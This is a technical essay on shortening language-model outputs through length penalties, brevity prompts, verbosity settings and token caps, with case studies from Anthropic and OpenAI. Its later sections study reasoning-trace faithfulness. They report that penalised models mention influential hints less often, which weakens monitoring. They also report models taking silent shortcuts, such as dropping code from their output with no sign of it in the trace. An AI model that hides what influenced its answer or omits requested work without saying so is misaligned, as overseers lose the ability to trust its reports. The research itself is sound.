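An answer that exceeds the length limit receives a separate penalty. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on a cosine reward had steadier response lengths and accuracy than one trained on correctness alone, and it did better on other tasks.

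The rising curve for wrong answers encourages the policy to keep working when it hasn't found a solution. It also rewards padding, because a wrong answer that repeats itself gets the same reward as one of equal length that tries a new approach. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) makes the reward for right answers rise with length too, until it levels off at a target length. Padding a right answer that is well below the target can still raise its reward, so the paper's claim that there is no incentive to pad holds only beyond the target.

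Other methods don't penalize length until a response approaches or reaches a limit. The simplest version stops the response at a maximum length, and since an unfinished response has no final answer, it normally receives no reward. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* gives it a reward of −1, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer. *Correct, Concise and Complete* describes a softer version, in which the penalty starts at a threshold below the limit and gradually increases. If the threshold were 12,000 tokens, the limit 16,000 and the increase linear, a 14,000-token response would receive half of the maximum penalty. This protects against excessively long responses but doesn't penalize padding in responses below the threshold.

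### Budgets in the prompt

All these penalties build a single trade-off between length and accuracy into the model. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, train a model to accept a different budget for each request. They add an instruction to every training problem, "Think for N tokens", with N drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward for matching the budget is

reward = accuracy − α × | N − length |

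With their α of 0.0003, missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3. A second version treats N as a maximum:

reward = accuracy × clip( α × (N − length) + 0.5, between 0 and 1 )

At the same α, a right answer receives a reward of 0.5 if it uses exactly N tokens, 0.8 if it uses 1,000 fewer, and 0.2 if it uses 1,000 more. The gradual slope matters because a hard cut-off would give the policy no signal about how close its answer was to N tokens.

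Average lengths were within about 3% of the target on mathematics problems, but missed it by 20% to 40% on unfamiliar kinds of task. The exact version was about 1% less accurate than the same base model trained with a 4,000-token context and no budget, while the maximum version matched it. Training also taught the model to reason briefly. When its budget kept it to about 720 tokens, the maximum version solved 46.2% of problems across four mathematics benchmarks, while an ordinary model of the same size solved 41.0% using 752 tokens.

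Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that the exact version rewards a model for meeting the target length even when fewer tokens would do. A model told to think for 3,600 tokens about an easy sum therefore gets a higher reward for padding than for stopping early. The maximum version is better for reducing wordiness, and training on the exact version first can prepare a model for it. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a larger reasoning model with about 300 steps of the exact reward followed by about 100 of the maximum one, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

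### What a final-answer check leaves out

Suppose a problem asks for the largest value of a function between two points. In one attempt, the model finds where the slope is zero and answers 12, using 400 tokens. In another, it also checks both end points, where the value could be higher, and gives the same answer in 600 tokens. If 12 is right, both attempts count as correct, but under the scoring in the earlier example, the shorter one would earn 0.92 and the longer one 0.84.

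The best defence of length penalties in chat was that the quality score falls when useful content disappears. On reasoning problems, the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so a passage raises it only by making a correct answer more likely. Checking the end points helps on some problems, so it earns some credit in training over many problems. But an explanation of why the method applies may not affect the answer at all, even if a student would need it. In that case even a tiny penalty favours removing it, just as it favours removing padding. The argument that length penalties treat a symptom is therefore stronger for reasoning than for chat.

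Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *InfoDensity* that rewards based on length and correctness leave the intermediate reasoning steps unsupervised, so a model can learn to produce reasoning traces that are short but incomplete.

Length penalties are easier to justify when the reasoning is hidden. If nobody reads the trace, explanation that doesn't improve the answer only wastes compute, and a reward based only on accuracy and length measures nearly everything the developer cares about. This seems right when the trace really is hidden and the accuracy check covers everything the user needs. The argument is weaker for code, since a program can pass its tests and still lack error handling that the tests don't cover. It also fails if people use the trace to find mistakes or to monitor the model.

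Arora and Zanette's penalty counts the final reply as well as the reasoning trace, so it can shorten what the user reads even when the trace is hidden. If a marker separates the trace from the reply, the developer can count only the tokens before the marker and judge the reply by other means.

### Setting and scheduling the penalty

The first run should use a corrected loss and no length penalty. Arora and Zanette's models wrote shorter responses on MATH and AIME after training without a penalty (α = 0), so some of the reduction in length may not require one. This run also provides a baseline for measuring any harm a penalty does.

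For a penalty like Arora and Zanette's, α sets how much accuracy a model can lose by giving shorter answers and still earn more reward. A right answer of average length earns 1 − 0.5α, and one that is a standard deviation shorter earns about 1 − 0.27α. At α = 0.1, the shorter style earns more total reward if it loses less than 2.4% of the right answers. At α = 0.4, the limit is 10%. Arora and Zanette tried 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and accuracy fell noticeably more at 0.4, so starting at 0.05 or 0.1 is safer. They attribute the larger drop to the speed of the change, which probably left the model too little time to adapt.

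A relative penalty also has no built-in stopping point. As the policy's answers get shorter, the mean length in the formula falls, so an answer that was once shorter than average becomes average. The developer therefore needs a stopping rule, such as a minimum accuracy on hard problems outside the training set. O1-Pruner, one of the methods in the survey *Stop Overthinking* (2025), avoids the falling mean by comparing lengths with those of reference responses.

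Most schedules train for accuracy first and add the length term later. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses two stages, the first of which is expected to lengthen responses because the policy mostly gets negative rewards. Moonshot AI trained Kimi k1.5 without a length penalty at first because applying it from the start can slow learning. A model that can't yet solve a problem has no right answers to shorten, and an early penalty may remove the exploratory reasoning it needs to find one.

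The training problems need to include some that the model solves only part of the time. If it solves every problem, a length penalty on correct answers is the only training signal. The problems don't have to cover every subject in which the model will be used. *Correct, Concise and Complete* trained only on mathematics and found that responses also became shorter on science questions, code and long documents, with little loss of accuracy.

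### Signs of collapse

A length penalty can make responses shrink until the model hardly reasons at all, but this collapse can also happen without one. Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with ordinary GRPO on four problems it couldn't solve. All the advantages were zero, so only the KL penalty influenced training, and responses quickly fell below 80 tokens. They suspect that shorter responses incur a smaller KL penalty. On eight easy problems, learning stopped once the model solved them all. A developer should track the share of problems whose sampled responses are all right or all wrong, and replace those problems when the share becomes large.

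In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with plain GRPO to answer questions about audio gradually stopped reasoning, and its average response length fell almost to zero. Adding a reward for substantive reasoning steps without a length penalty made responses grow without limit, and correctness didn't improve to match. Using both the reward and a length penalty kept length within a narrow band.

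Average length alone is a late and ambiguous sign of trouble, because a fall from 4,000 tokens to 2,000 may be exactly what the developer wants. Plotting the lengths of right and wrong answers separately, next to accuracy on easy and hard problems, is more informative. If wrong answers shrink much faster than right ones, the policy may have stopped attempting hard problems. If accuracy falls only on hard problems, the penalty is probably removing useful reasoning. If responses keep growing after the reward has levelled off, the likely causes are division by length in the loss or a reward that favours long wrong answers. Arora and Zanette saved a copy of the model every ten steps, which lets a developer return to a point before accuracy fell and continue with a smaller α.

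## Word limits, token caps and instructions to be brief

Most people who want shorter answers use a model that someone else trained, so they can't change its reward or its loss. They can ask for brevity in the prompt, choose a lower verbosity or effort setting, or cap the number of tokens. If they run the model themselves, they can also raise the probability that it stops. A request for brevity influences the whole answer, including what gets left out, while a cap only cuts off the end.

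### Asking for a shorter answer

Developers put standing instructions in a system prompt, text that the model receives before the user's first message. An instruction to be brief takes almost no effort and works with any assistant, so it is usually the method to try first.

The effect varies a lot between models. In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models a system prompt that asked for a complete answer within about 200 words. Qwen2.5-3B wrote 68% fewer tokens, but Mistral-7B wrote only about 18% fewer. Larger models can also stay wordy when told to be concise, as GPT-4 did in the tests of verbosity compensation.

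Unlike a length term in training, an instruction can specify which padding to leave out, such as restating the question or offering further help. How well the model separates padding from content then depends on how accurately it interprets the question. An instruction that gives only a number lacks this advantage.

Numeric limits are easier to check, however, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* recommends concrete length limits, especially for coding agents and business use. Its sample specification starts with a default of three to six sentences. One risk is that a model will lengthen a short answer to get closer to the limit. In a test by Alyosify's group, Mistral-7B normally answered a mathematics question in 183 tokens but used 260 with the group's full method, which includes the 200-word instruction.

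An instruction to be brief that corrected an older model could also make a newer one too terse. OpenAI advises developers who move to GPT-6.2 Astra to reconsider phrases such as "be concise", because this model already writes more briefly. The earlier GPT-6 Astra tends towards detailed, formatted responses, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*.

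### Verbosity and effort settings

Some providers offer a verbosity setting, which mainly affects the reply, and an effort setting, which affects how much the model reasons before or between replies. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* describes verbosity as a general token range set at the system prompt level. Developers and users can still steer the length within that range. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5 gives medium as the default and suggests low as a starting point for concise responses.

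The verbosity setting is convenient when an application needs all its replies to be shorter. It can't selectively keep warnings and remove greetings, so a developer who knows what padding to expect should add an instruction to omit it. The setting also affects code. With GPT-5.2, low verbosity produces shorter code with little commentary, while medium and high produce more structured code with explanations. A programmer who has to maintain the code may need those explanations.

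Lowering the effort setting makes sense when reasoning takes too long or costs too much. It's a poor way to fix padded replies, because turning reasoning on or off barely changed the length of GPT-5.2's visible answers in tests by Borisov and colleagues. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced a similar control for ChatGPT users, a slider for how much thought goes into each response.

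The right effort level is hard to judge from averages. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its coding assistant, from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks at medium effort. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. It reversed the change on 7 April, after users said they would rather start with higher intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

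### What a token cap cuts off

A maximum output setting stops generation when the response reaches a certain number of tokens. An ordinary model doesn't adjust its answer to fit this limit, unlike a model trained to follow a token budget in its prompt. If a developer caps answer A, the padded 90-word reply about limescale, at 30 words, it ends at "fill the kettle", before the reader learns what to fill it with. Trimming it back to the last complete sentence leaves 24 words and none of the three useful facts. Answer B gives all three in 30 words.

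A token cap protects against runaway outputs and unexpected bills. It should be set well above the length of the longest useful answer, and the developer should record how often responses reach it. If many do, either the cap is too low or the developer needs another way to make the model write less. If the cap also counts the reasoning trace, a model can use up its allowance before it starts the reply.

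### Making the model more likely to stop

Alyosify's group tried to get the savings of a cap without its abrupt endings. Their method, MinimalLM, needs no training. It combines the 200-word instruction with a gradual increase in the score of the end marker, also called the stop token. At each step, the program calculates

new stop score = stop score + b × g × 1.1 × p^1.5 × m

Here m is the gap between the scores of the most likely token and the stop token. The value p rises from 0 to 1 as the response grows from about the 25th to about the 50th percentile of the model's usual lengths. The factor g depends on how uncertain the model is about its next token. The completeness gate b is 1 if the text so far ends with a complete sentence or a closed structure, such as a finished block of code, and 0 otherwise.

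If b and g are both 1, the boost closes 39% of the gap at the midpoint between the two lengths, and the model keeps writing. At the upper length it closes 110% of the gap, so the stop token becomes the most likely token. With the study's settings, the boost takes effect only after about 380 tokens, so it does not reduce padding in a short reply like answer A.

The boost also can't remove padding from the middle of an answer. When the model always picks the most likely token, as it did in these tests, changing only the stop score just ends the ordinary answer earlier. Alyosify and colleagues first tried to detect redundant passages during generation, but the signal they used changed only 12 of 24,021 token choices. Stopping at a redundant passage often discarded useful information that came later.

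They tested six configurations on 330 questions with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, producing 5,940 answers. They used a fixed rule to identify answers that the boost or a 1,024-token cap had cut off mid-sentence or inside an unfinished structure. They used another model, Phi-4, to judge whether answers were incomplete and to score them out of 10.

| Configuration | Score | Fewer tokens | Judged incomplete | Cut off |
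|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 8.42 | – | 14.7% | 5.7% |
| MinimalLM | 8.04 | 47.6% | 23.4% | 0.0% |
| Instruction only | 8.07 | 45.3% | 22.0% | 0.6% |
| Stop-token boost only | 7.51 | 32.6% | 55.2% | 59.3% |
| MinimalLM without the instruction | 8.22 | 19.8% | 21.7% | 0.3% |
| MinimalLM without the completeness gate | 7.83 | 50.8% | 31.6% | 17.3% |

The boost alone passed the similarity test the researchers set in advance, although it cut off 59.3% of the answers. The test used BERTScore, which compares two texts through vectors that represent their tokens. The first part of an answer closely resembles the whole answer, so the score stays high even when the ending is missing. In one case, Mistral-7B was asked to explain the base rate fallacy and give five examples. Its ordinary answer took 618 tokens. With the boost alone, it stopped at 390 tokens, in the middle of the third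 example. With the full method, it gave all five examples in 421 tokens.

In MinimalLM, the instruction to be brief saved 45.3% of tokens on its own, compared with 47.6% for the full method, which adds the boost. Quality scores were about the same. The boost helped more with Mistral-7B, the model that followed the instruction least, raising the saving from about 18% to 23%. A developer whose model already follows a brevity instruction has little reason to add the boost.

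Planning a short answer worked much better than shortening a long one. When Alyosify and colleagues truncated the ordinary answers to match MinimalLM's token savings, the truncated answers scored 6.46 for quality, or 6.82 after trimming to the last complete sentence. MinimalLM scored 8.04, even though its answers kept less of the ordinary answers' content (37% against 58%). This is another reason not to use similarity to the original answer as the main test.

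The gate ensures that an answer ends properly, but the answer can still omit something the user asked for. Phi-4 flagged 22.9% of MinimalLM's answers as missing information, compared with 12.6% of the ordinary ones. These labels agreed poorly with the judgments of human readers, who found none of 24 MinimalLM answers incomplete. That sample is too small to settle the question, because if about 12% of MinimalLM's answers were incomplete, a sample of 24 would still contain no incomplete ones about one time in 20.

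The savings by subject come from a single question each, all answered by Mistral-7B:

| Subject | Ordinary tokens | MinimalLM tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 784 | 300 | −62% |
| Science | 629 | 330 | −48% |
| Health | 669 | 407 | −39% |
| History | 645 | 405 | −37% |
| Law | 429 | 286 | −33% |
| Economics | 520 | 383 | −26% |
| Writing | 374 | 288 | −23% |
| Mathematics | 183 | 260 | +42% |

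With one question per subject, these figures can't show that programming answers contain more padding than legal ones. They fit the simpler explanation that a fixed target cuts long answers more than short ones. The health answers also show that a brevity instruction can change the content. The shorter answer on preventing and managing type 2 diabetes left out stopping smoking and managing stress. It also gave medication its own item, while the longer answer mentioned it only in passing.

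MinimalLM needs access to the model's token scores, so it suits people who run an open model themselves. It cut the time for single responses by 19% to 68%. The reduction was smaller, 5% to 55%, when the computer processed questions in fixed batches, because each batch had to wait for its longest answer.

### Anthropic's 25-word and 100-word limits

A brevity instruction can do harm that ordinary testing misses, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Code in April 2026. Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote more than its predecessor, which the company said made it smarter on hard problems but also used more tokens. Anthropic tried to reduce the verbosity through training, prompting and changes to how the product displayed the model's thinking. One line in the system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".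 A tool call is a step in which the model acts through other software, such as reading a file or running a test.

Anthropic tested the prompt internally for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released the prompt with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating complaints about Claude Code, it later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider range of tests. On one test, Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6 both did 3% worse with the limits in place. Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

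Anthropic says that the limits harmed coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so it's unclear from the incident how much harm they would do in a different prompt, or which of the two was responsible. The 25-word limit on text between tool calls is a plausible cause, because the exception for tasks that need more detail applied only to final responses, and what a model writes between tool calls can help it later, much like a reasoning trace. For example, a note about why a test failed may guide the next change to the code. Limiting these notes saves little reading for a user who looks only at the result.

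The drop appeared in one evaluation, and Anthropic gives no margin of error. Chance is a less likely explanation because both models showed the drop, but the result is still weak evidence against word limits in general. The complaints are even weaker evidence, because many came before 16 April and Anthropic also traced the problems to the lower effort setting and a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning.

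The stronger lesson is that several weeks of tests can miss a loss if they don't include the kind of task where it occurs. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It also plans to add a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might reduce intelligence.

### Shorter answers in ChatGPT

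OpenAI shortened ChatGPT's default answers for some users on 29 October 2026. The change affected GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list as the model for the Free and Go plans. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI wanted to make answers more concise and reduce excessive flattery. Plus and Pro subscribers get the new version only after they use up their message allowance for the main GPT-6 model.

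Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes OpenAI's own test results. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, the average answer fell from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, or about 12%. The scores fell too:

| Test | Earlier October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
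| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The new version also had higher factual error rates on all six of OpenAI's measures, although it still did better than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. The main HealthBench score is adjusted for length, so a preference for longer answers probably doesn't explain the drop in that score. The drop was twice as large on the hard questions, where an answer may need more detail.

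The update made the answers modestly shorter, and their quality fell measurably. It also changed their tone, so these results can't show that brevity caused the errors. The drop of about 3 points on MentalHealthBench is a little over twice what chance would typically produce, if the margin of error was similar for both versions.

Changes to length can also have less predictable effects. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini within a week of deploying it, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The version was meant to improve response length, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags.

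### Testing a brevity instruction before release

A developer can use the following steps, in order, to test a brevity instruction or a change to a verbosity or effort setting.

1. Read about 50 current responses and mark the text that readers don't need. If most of it is of one kind, such as closing offers, write an instruction that names it. If there is little to mark, leave the prompt alone.

2. Collect real requests that include short questions, questions with several parts, hard problems and long tasks with tool calls. For each one, write down beforehand what a successful response must contain or achieve.

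3. Decide how much loss is acceptable, separately for easy and hard requests. A saving of 30% in tokens may justify a slightly less detailed answer to a casual question, but not a failed coding task.

4. Run the complete product with and without the instruction, keeping the model, tools and other settings the same. If the instruction has several lines, also remove them one at a time. OpenAI likewise tells developers to evaluate its suggested prompts with their own model and workload.

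5. Measure task success, coverage of the required points, factual errors and unfinished endings. Count the words in the reply separately from the reasoning trace and the text between tool calls.

6. Check that the test is large enough. Suppose that, out of 1,000 tasks, 65 that used to succeed now fail and 35 that used to fail now succeed. The net loss is 30 tasks, or 3 points, while chance would typically produce a difference of about 10 tasks (the square root of the 100 changed results). With 100 tasks and the same rates, the net loss would be about 3 tasks and chance would typically produce a difference of about 3, so the test would probably miss the drop.

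7. Give a sample of the short answers to people who haven't seen the long ones, and ask them to act on what they read. After long tasks, GPT-6.2 can carry abbreviations and jargon from its working into the final answer, as Search Engine Journal reports from OpenAI's guide.

8. Release the instruction to a small share of users, with no other changes at the same time, and keep a comparison group. Watch for more follow-up questions, abandoned tasks and content flags as well as complaints. Keep the old prompt ready, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

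## Side effects of length pressure on reasoning and readability

Length penalties can do more than remove padding. In tests, some penalised models lose accuracy or take shortcuts, and their reasoning traces can give a different picture of how they reached an answer. There is also evidence that pressure for short text makes sentences harder to read. Most of these experiments used small models, so they are a better guide to which effects are possible than to how common they are in commercial assistants.

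### Accuracy as the penalty increases

Arora and Zanette tested their penalised models on five benchmarks, two of which contain no mathematics. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter model trained with no penalty (α = 0) and with their strongest penalty (α = 0.4). The training was otherwise the same, so the differences come from the penalty.

| Test | Tokens, α = 0 | Tokens, α = 0.4 | Accuracy, α = 0 | Accuracy, α = 0.4 |
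|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 1,271 | 133 | 92.6% | 83.6% |
| MATH | 3,416 | 1,678 | 92.7% | 84.4% |
| AIME | 11,800 | 8,798 | 54.1% | 49.9% |
| Common-sense questions | 623 | 415 | 66.2% | 65.3% |
| Logical deduction | 3,411 | 1,627 | 82.2% | 77.7% |

Results with the weaker penalties suggest that length penalties remove padding first and useful reasoning later. On the grade-school problems, α = 0.1 cut the average response by 58%, to 528 tokens, and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Cutting responses further, from 528 tokens to 133, lowered accuracy by another 6.7 points. Accuracy fell most on these easy problems because the penalty shortened their responses most, so a developer who watches only hard problems could miss the loss.

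Even the strongest penalty left some padding. When asked for the sum of 1 and 1, the original model wrote more than a page covering Boolean algebra, the axioms of arithmetic and toy cars. After training with α at 0.4, it wrote a few lines but still listed "identify the numbers" and "perform the addition" as separate steps. The same model had lost nine points on grade-school problems, where it had stopped writing some of the working it needed.

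### Shortcuts after penalised training

Benchmark scores don't show what a model has stopped doing. In early 2026, two researchers looked for such changes in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, after training it on mathematics problems with Arora and Zanette's length penalty. They gave it a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. Before training, the model worked through the text word by word and was right in 94% of attempts. After 100 training steps with α at 0.4, it was right in 84%. In half the failures, it had checked a paragraph at a time and reported no errors.

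With 100 attempts for each model, the drop is about 2.3 times the typical chance difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the test used only one text. It also compared the penalised model with the model before any reinforcement learning, so some of the change may have come from reinforcement learning itself rather than the penalty. The penalty is a plausible cause because checking whole paragraphs saves a lot of tokens. When told to think step by step, the model went back to checking word by word, which suggests that it had kept the ability and changed only its default method.

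Each task in a coding test was to take one function out of a larger block of code, make it stand alone and return the complete program. The most heavily penalised model wrote the new function correctly, but on two of the tasks it often stopped copying the rest of the block where the old function had been, leaving out everything after that point. Its performance recovered fully when the researchers reordered the code so that a later part also needed an edit.

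They regard this as a mild fault, since the model still made every change that required thought. That seems too generous, because the request was for the complete program, and a user who replaces the old file with the new output loses working code. The user already had the missing functions, so they contained no new information, but the user still needed them in the output. The researchers also had another language model read the reasoning traces for signs of the omission, and it found none.

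The effects on replies to people were smaller. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, all three models refused tersely more often and with an explanation less often, but they complied with almost the same share of requests. On 100 ordinary chat requests, a judge model compared the penalised Qwen3-4B with a version trained without a penalty and found almost no difference in false claims, confusion, tone or amount of information. This is good evidence that training on short mathematical answers need not remove content from chat replies, although 100 requests are too few to detect a loss as small as the 3% that Anthropic traced to its word limits.

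### Whether the trace gives the real reason

A reasoning trace is faithful if it shows what led the model to its answer. People who read traces to find mistakes or misconduct depend on the traces being faithful. A common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model chooses C with the hint but not without it, the hint probably changed its answer. The tester then checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

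The two researchers report that Arora and Zanette searched traces for keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor", and concluded that length penalties reduce faithfulness. The researchers' own definition was stricter. A trace counted as faithful only if a language model judged that it gave the hint as a reason for the answer, which excluded traces that mentioned the professor but then described the reasoning as independent. The researchers tested about 5,000 questions with several kinds of hint. By their definition, faithfulness increased with the length penalty in Qwen3-4B, Nemotron-Nano-8B and Arora and Zanette's own 7-billion-parameter model. The more the penalty had shortened a model's traces on mathematics problems, the more faithful its traces were on the hint test.

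Both findings can be true of the same model. In this invented example, the hint changes the model's answers to 100 questions before penalised training and 100 after.

| | Gives the hint as a reason | Mentions it but claims independence | Doesn't mention it | Faithful by keyword | Faithful by reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 30 | 30 | 70% | 40% |
| After | 50 | 10 | 40 | 60% | 50% |

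The keyword rate falls while the stricter rate rises, because the penalty mainly removes traces that mention the hint and then dismiss it. When the researchers counted every mention as faithful, they reproduced the earlier results within the margin of error for all but one model, which supports the view that the definitions explain most of the disagreement. But the researchers had to try the hint in several positions in the prompt before the results matched, and its position alone changed the rates considerably.

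The traces that don't mention the hint matter most for monitoring. A reader who sees the professor's opinion in a trace can suspect its influence, even if the model denies it. If the trace omits the opinion, the reader has no evidence of that influence. The keyword result therefore still shows a loss for monitoring, even if the remaining mentions are more candid.

NeuronFeed's *Length penalties in AI reasoning models reduce transparency without stopping bias* describes another study with a similar result. Researchers trained versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B to reason at different lengths. Mentions of misleading hints were 7 to 35 percentage points less frequent in the shortened traces, but the hints changed the final answers at nearly the same rate. The article is a news summary, so it deserves less weight than a full account of the experiment.

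Shorter traces explain only part of the rise on the stricter definition. If short traces were already more faithful, a penalty could raise the average by making them more common. To test this, the two researchers combined the original model's faithfulness at each length with the lengths that the penalised model produced. For Qwen3-4B under the strongest penalty, this left about 59% of the increase unexplained. They also asked the models afterwards whether the hint had been a significant influence, using two opposite wordings to offset any tendency to answer yes. When the original trace had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely to acknowledge its influence.

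They have no convincing explanation for the increase. The training problems contained no hints, and the penalty applied only to correct answers, so nothing in the reward directly encouraged a model to disclose a hint. A selection effect is also possible, because the test covers only questions where the hint changed the answer. If training with the penalty changes which questions those are, the rates before and after training come from different sets of questions.

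The drop in mentions is better supported. Arora and Zanette's paper appeared at NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed conference, and the later project largely reproduced their result. The rise in stated reliance on the hint comes from an informal write-up of a short project, but that project used more models, a more meaningful definition and a control for length. Neither result justifies a general claim that length penalties make reasoning more or less honest. A developer who runs this test should report the three kinds of trace separately, because a single faithfulness rate can hide opposite changes among them.

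### Grammatical features that slow readers down

Length pressure can also make text harder to read without removing any facts. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted grammatical features that earlier research links to slow or difficult reading. Many of these features also save words, so a model under pressure to be brief might use them too often. The examples in this table are invented.

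| Feature | Example | Easier version | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | the kettle the landlord left | the kettle that the landlord left | No word marks the start of the clause |
| Verb made from a noun | vinegar the kettle | put vinegar in the kettle | The reader has to reinterpret the noun |
| Thing as the subject of a verb for living beings | the limescale fights back | the limescale is hard to remove | The subject and verb don't fit |
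| Three or more nouns in a row | kettle limescale removal | removing limescale from a kettle | The nouns can group in several ways |
| Related words far apart | the kettle on the shelf by the window leaks | the kettle leaks; it is on the shelf by the window | The reader has to remember the first word |
| Rare word combination | descaling cadence | how often to descale | The next word is hard to predict |

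Clark's group measured rare combinations in two ways, for seven measures in all. They studied 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were smaller Llama and Olmo models. The group collected 120 casual conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays. Another language model played the user in the conversations and coding sessions.

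All nine of the larger models paired inanimate subjects with animate verbs and used rare word combinations more often than people did. In conversation, most also put related words further apart, stacked more nouns and used more relative clauses without "that". The human baselines weaken these comparisons. For the first two features, the only baseline was a set of high-scoring essays by American school students, who may well write more simply than adult professionals. The baseline for conversation was film and television subtitles, which are mostly short spoken lines.

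In a second comparison, which doesn't need human writing, Clark and colleagues machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back into English. This keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. Most of the difficult features became less common, so a plainer wording was usually available. However, translation programs favour common phrases, so they might simplify any text in this way. Results from the smaller models partly address this concern. Text from Llama and the basic Olmo model changed much less, while text from Olmo's reasoning model changed about as much as text from the frontier models. This suggests that later training introduces the features, but it doesn't show that length pressure is the cause.

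The features were less pronounced in essays than in chat and coding. Each essay answered a single prompt, and Clark's group suggests that long exchanges encourage compression. The essays also differed in subject and style, so the comparison doesn't establish that explanation. Developers still have reason to test readability late in a long conversation or coding session as well as in the first reply.

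Newer models don't have to be harder to read. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons on features that usually predict reading difficulty. In eight of them, the margins of error didn't overlap. The comparisons don't show how Anthropic achieved this, or whether it changed a length penalty. Nobody measured how quickly or accurately people read the texts, so we don't know whether they were easier to read in practice.

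### Teaching a model to leave out "that"

Commercial models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a length penalty, so Clark and colleagues trained a small model themselves. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct received descriptions of events and had to turn each one into a single sentence. Every event had at least two acceptable versions with the same meaning. For example, the model could write "the book the professor wrote" or add one token and write "the book that the professor wrote". The reward was

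reward = correct × well-formed − λ × length

The first two values are each 1 or 0, length is in tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. A program checked that the sentence included every phrase from the description in the right role. It accepted either version, so only a difference in length could give one a higher reward than the other. Clark's group used the corrected loss and didn't rescale the rewards, so neither of those known problems explains the results.

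The experiment consisted of 24 training runs, covering four length penalties (0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 per token), with and without a KL penalty, and three random starting points for each combination. Without a KL penalty, the model almost always used the shorter version under every positive length penalty, whereas people vary their choice with the context. For the two constructions with an optional "that", the model left it out more than 98% of the time.

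Training without a length penalty or a KL penalty didn't preserve the model's original balance between the two versions. Its preference for the shorter one ended anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random starting point. When the reward doesn't distinguish between two versions and no KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior, small random differences in training can decide which one it prefers. Adding a length penalty makes the drift consistent across runs.

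The KL penalty made the change more gradual. In theory, as with the length term in DPO, each extra token lowers the log-odds of the longer version by λ / β, where λ is the length penalty per token and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose the model starts by choosing each of two versions half the time, the versions differ by one token, and β is 0.04, as in the study. The shorter version's share would rise to 56% at a λ of 0.01, 68% at 0.03 and 92% at 0.1. As β approaches zero, λ / β grows without limit, which explains why even a tiny penalty can eliminate the longer version. These figures describe the theoretical optimum, which a training run may not reach.

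The model also began to leave out "that" in similar phrases that weren't in the training data, such as "sure that" and "so that". Of four less closely related constructions, only one changed. The model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house", but only without a KL penalty. Another construction had little room to change because the original model already used its shorter form almost every time. The other two didn't change.

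The experiment shows that a length penalty can change grammar even when the model keeps all the content. But the model had only 1.5 billion parameters and wrote single sentences, and it didn't learn to stack nouns or turn them into verbs. Leaving out "that" is one of the milder features in the study and often does no harm. The link to commercial models is indirect, since developers reward many things besides brevity and most don't publish the details.

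### Why some redundancy helps

A word such as "that" can help a reader even if it adds no fact. One explanation is uniform information density, the idea that speakers spread information evenly so that no single word overloads the listener. Here, a word's information measures how unpredictable it is:

information = −log₂(probability of the word in its context)

A word with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of information, and a word with a probability of one eighth carries 3 bits. Bits per word differ from the useful facts per word in the kettle answers, since a surprising word may be useless to the reader.

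Suppose that after "mentioned", the chance of a new clause is one in eight (3 bits), and the chance that such a clause begins with "we" is one in four (2 bits). In "He mentioned we were late", the word "we" carries all 5 bits, because it both starts the clause and names its subject. In "He mentioned that we were late", "that" carries 3 bits and "we" carries 2. The total is the same, but the largest load on one word falls from 5 bits to 3. This calculation ignores how often writers omit "that".

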